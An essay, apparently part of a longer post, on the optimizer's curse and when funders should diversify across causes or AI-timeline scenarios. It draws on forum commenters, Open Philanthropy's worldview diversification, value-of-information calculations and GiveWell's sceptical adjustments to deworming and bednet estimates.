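Commenters on titotal's post also debated whether the optimizer's curse is a reason to diversify. David T argued that a funder or movement should not put the vast majority of its efforts into one cause. Another commenter, simon, liked the idea but doubted that it followed, and asked what assumptions it required.

Max Reith answered with a simple model in which each person can work on only one cause, people's errors are independent, and every extra worker reduces the risk from a cause. In this model, spreading people across causes is better on average than concentrating them if each extra worker achieves less than the one before, but not if every worker achieves the same amount. simon replied that diminishing returns were an additional assumption, and that without them, noise in the estimates would not be enough to favor spreading people out.

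David T thought noise in the estimates was reason enough to divide effort among several threats. David T argued that someone who backs only the threat that looks worst has probably picked the one with the largest error and neglected the one that is truly worst, which a wider spread of effort is more likely to cover. simon objected that with independent errors of equal size, the option that looks best is still the most likely to be best.

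simon is right about average results. Suppose three scenarios have chances of 40%, 30% and 30% of coming about, and work on the other two is then wasted. An equal split is certain to put a third of the effort in the right place, but backing the first scenario puts 40% of it there on average. The split is better only for someone who cares about avoiding total failure, or if returns diminish. simon mentions one reason to care about failure, which is that a funder with little to show for its work may attract fewer donations later.

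With diminishing returns, a planner can use the leverage-weighted shares directly. Suppose each doubling of effort in a scenario adds the same amount of value, and that this amount is proportional to the scenario's probability times its leverage. If m_i is the effort spent on scenario *i*, the planner wants to maximise

p_1 × L_1 × log m_1 + … + p_n × L_n × log m_n

for a fixed total effort. At the best split, moving a little effort from one scenario to another gains nothing, so p_i × L_i / m_i must be the same for every scenario. Each scenario's share of effort therefore equals its leverage-weighted share. If returns don't diminish at all, everything should go to the scenario with the highest product.

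Dividing effort in this way also makes errors in leverage estimates less harmful. Suppose a funder uses Levin's uncorrected shares (44%, 24%, 19% and 13%) when a shrinkage weight of one half would have been right (28%, 27%, 21% and 25%). Under the same assumption about returns, the mistake is as bad as losing about 7% of the budget.

As simon noted, diminishing returns matter more for a movement than for an individual. One person rarely does enough work to exhaust the best opportunities in a scenario, so they should choose the scenario where an extra person would add most, given what everyone else is doing. A field can therefore act on Ord's case for planning across many dates more easily than someone choosing a career can.

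Averaging estimates can reduce diversification. In Reith's model, people end up working on different causes because they make different errors. If a whole field averages its estimates and everyone then works on the top scenario, that variety is lost, and the field would have to divide people between scenarios deliberately.

simon's own argument for diversification was about incentives. If people know that a funder backs whatever scores highest, they may supply information that favours their own cause, perhaps without meaning to. The funder's errors are then no longer random. David T agreed that the temptation is greater when one winner takes all the money.

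With Levin's figures, someone who exaggerated the multiplier for 2029–2032 from 1 to just over 1.8 would move that period into first place. Its share of the funding would rise from zero to 100% if the top period received all the money, but from 24% to about 36% if the money were divided in proportion to leverage. Dividing the money therefore weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. simon had not worked the argument out in detail and couldn't say how much diversification it would justify.

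### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has divided its money among very different causes for about a decade. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as funding evidence-backed charities for the global poor. The funder's policy is to put significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

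Karnofsky's argument from expected value depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that in some causes, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. Spending one unit of money on each produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending all ten on the best produces 5 × 2 = 10. With these returns, concentrating beats an even split only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. He accepted that the argument fails if one option is better by orders of magnitude.

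Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. It says the most compelling reason for the policy is that moral views may have no common scale. In an earlier update, Open Philanthropy said that judging every grant by one measure would probably put nearly all its resources behind a single worldview, which it did not want.

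That reason doesn't apply to a choice between AI scenarios, because a planner can value the same outcome in 2027 and 2045. Diminishing returns do apply, as does Karnofsky's further point that a funder with staff and contacts in several areas can expand quickly in one of them if its views change. Coefficient Giving says that smaller donors, or those with stronger convictions, can reasonably focus on one area. Ben West, commenting on titotal's post, thought worldview diversification partly addresses the optimizer's curse, but doubted that it does so by exactly the right amount.

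### Investigating before committing

Shrinkage can move a scenario out of first place because its estimate is uncertain, but that uncertainty can also make the scenario more worth studying. Jack_S made this point about speculative threats in a comment on titotal's post, adding that good research also helps others decide what to work on.

In the earlier shrinkage example, scenario A was familiar and had a corrected expected leverage of 3.6, while scenario B was unfamiliar and had 2.7. If the two are equally probable, the planner should prepare for A. But there is still about a 21% chance that B's true leverage is higher than A's expected 3.6. If a study could reveal B's true leverage, the planner would switch to B in those cases and otherwise stay with A. Expected leverage would rise by about 0.68, from 3.6 to 4.3. Learning A's true leverage would add only 0.14.

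A real study would be less accurate. If it gave a fresh, independent estimate of B that was typically off by a factor of 2, it would add about 0.48. It would be worth doing if it used less than about 12% of the planner's available effort.

The next table varies the accuracy of the original estimate for B, which stays at 6.

| Typical error in B's estimate | B's expected leverage | Value of learning B's true leverage |
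|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.15 |
| Factor of 3 | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| Factor of 5 | 2.7 | 0.68 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.3 | 0.55 |

B's expected leverage falls steadily as the errors grow, but the value of studying B rises and then falls. Among these cases, that value is highest when the two scenarios are nearly tied, because new evidence is then most likely to change the choice between them.

These figures assume a prior in which true leverage typically varies by a factor of 3. But people with different priors can agree that the study is worth doing even if they disagree about which scenario to favor. A planner who thought leverage varied by a factor of 10 would prefer B from the start, and would still value learning B's true leverage at about 1.4.

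Research would be most useful if it checked facts behind the estimates, such as how fast the number of people working on AI risk is growing. But if the scenario is full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, a six-month study begun in December 2026 would take almost half the time left.

### How GiveWell handles the problem

GiveWell's sceptical adjustments to individual inputs can be very large. The best-known case is deworming, which means giving children drugs that kill parasitic worms. A trial in Kenya implied that this raised their income as adults by about 10%. GiveWell multiplies that figure by 0.13, which leaves about 1.3%. It does so because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on outcomes such as schooling seem too small to explain it. But it takes the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs roughly at face value, because several good trials gave similar results.

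Noah Haber, a critic who won a prize from GiveWell, recommended ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of results. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice. It also finds individual inputs easier to judge than the final result, since people have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise incomes than of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. When a result looks wrong, GiveWell prefers to look for the input responsible.

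GiveWell admits it doesn't know whether its adjustments are right, because it seldom observes the true values. titotal agrees that a further correction on top of the 0.13 multiplier would be a mistake, but suspects GiveWell judges each programme in isolation and so may still favour the more uncertain ones.

Outsiders provide some of the fresh estimates. GiveWell received 49 entries in a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, re-estimated the benefits of deworming assuming that they fade over time. Under that assumption, many of the deworming charities GiveWell recommended fell below its threshold of ten times the value of giving cash. GiveWell wrote in a December 2024 update to *Combination Deworming* (2013) that it was not expanding its deworming grants and was ending support in some places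 where it thought further funding was unlikely to be cost-effective.

GiveWell had not been sceptical enough of its adjustments for insecticide resistance, which reduced the estimated effect of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The test results were so noisy that GiveWell suspected most of the difference was error, and it proposed moving each country's figure toward a regional average. Planners can check estimates for neighbouring dates in a similar way. Levin's multipliers fall from 3 to 1 between the end of 2028 and the start of 2029, and a planner who finds no reason for such a sharp drop could move the two figures closer together.
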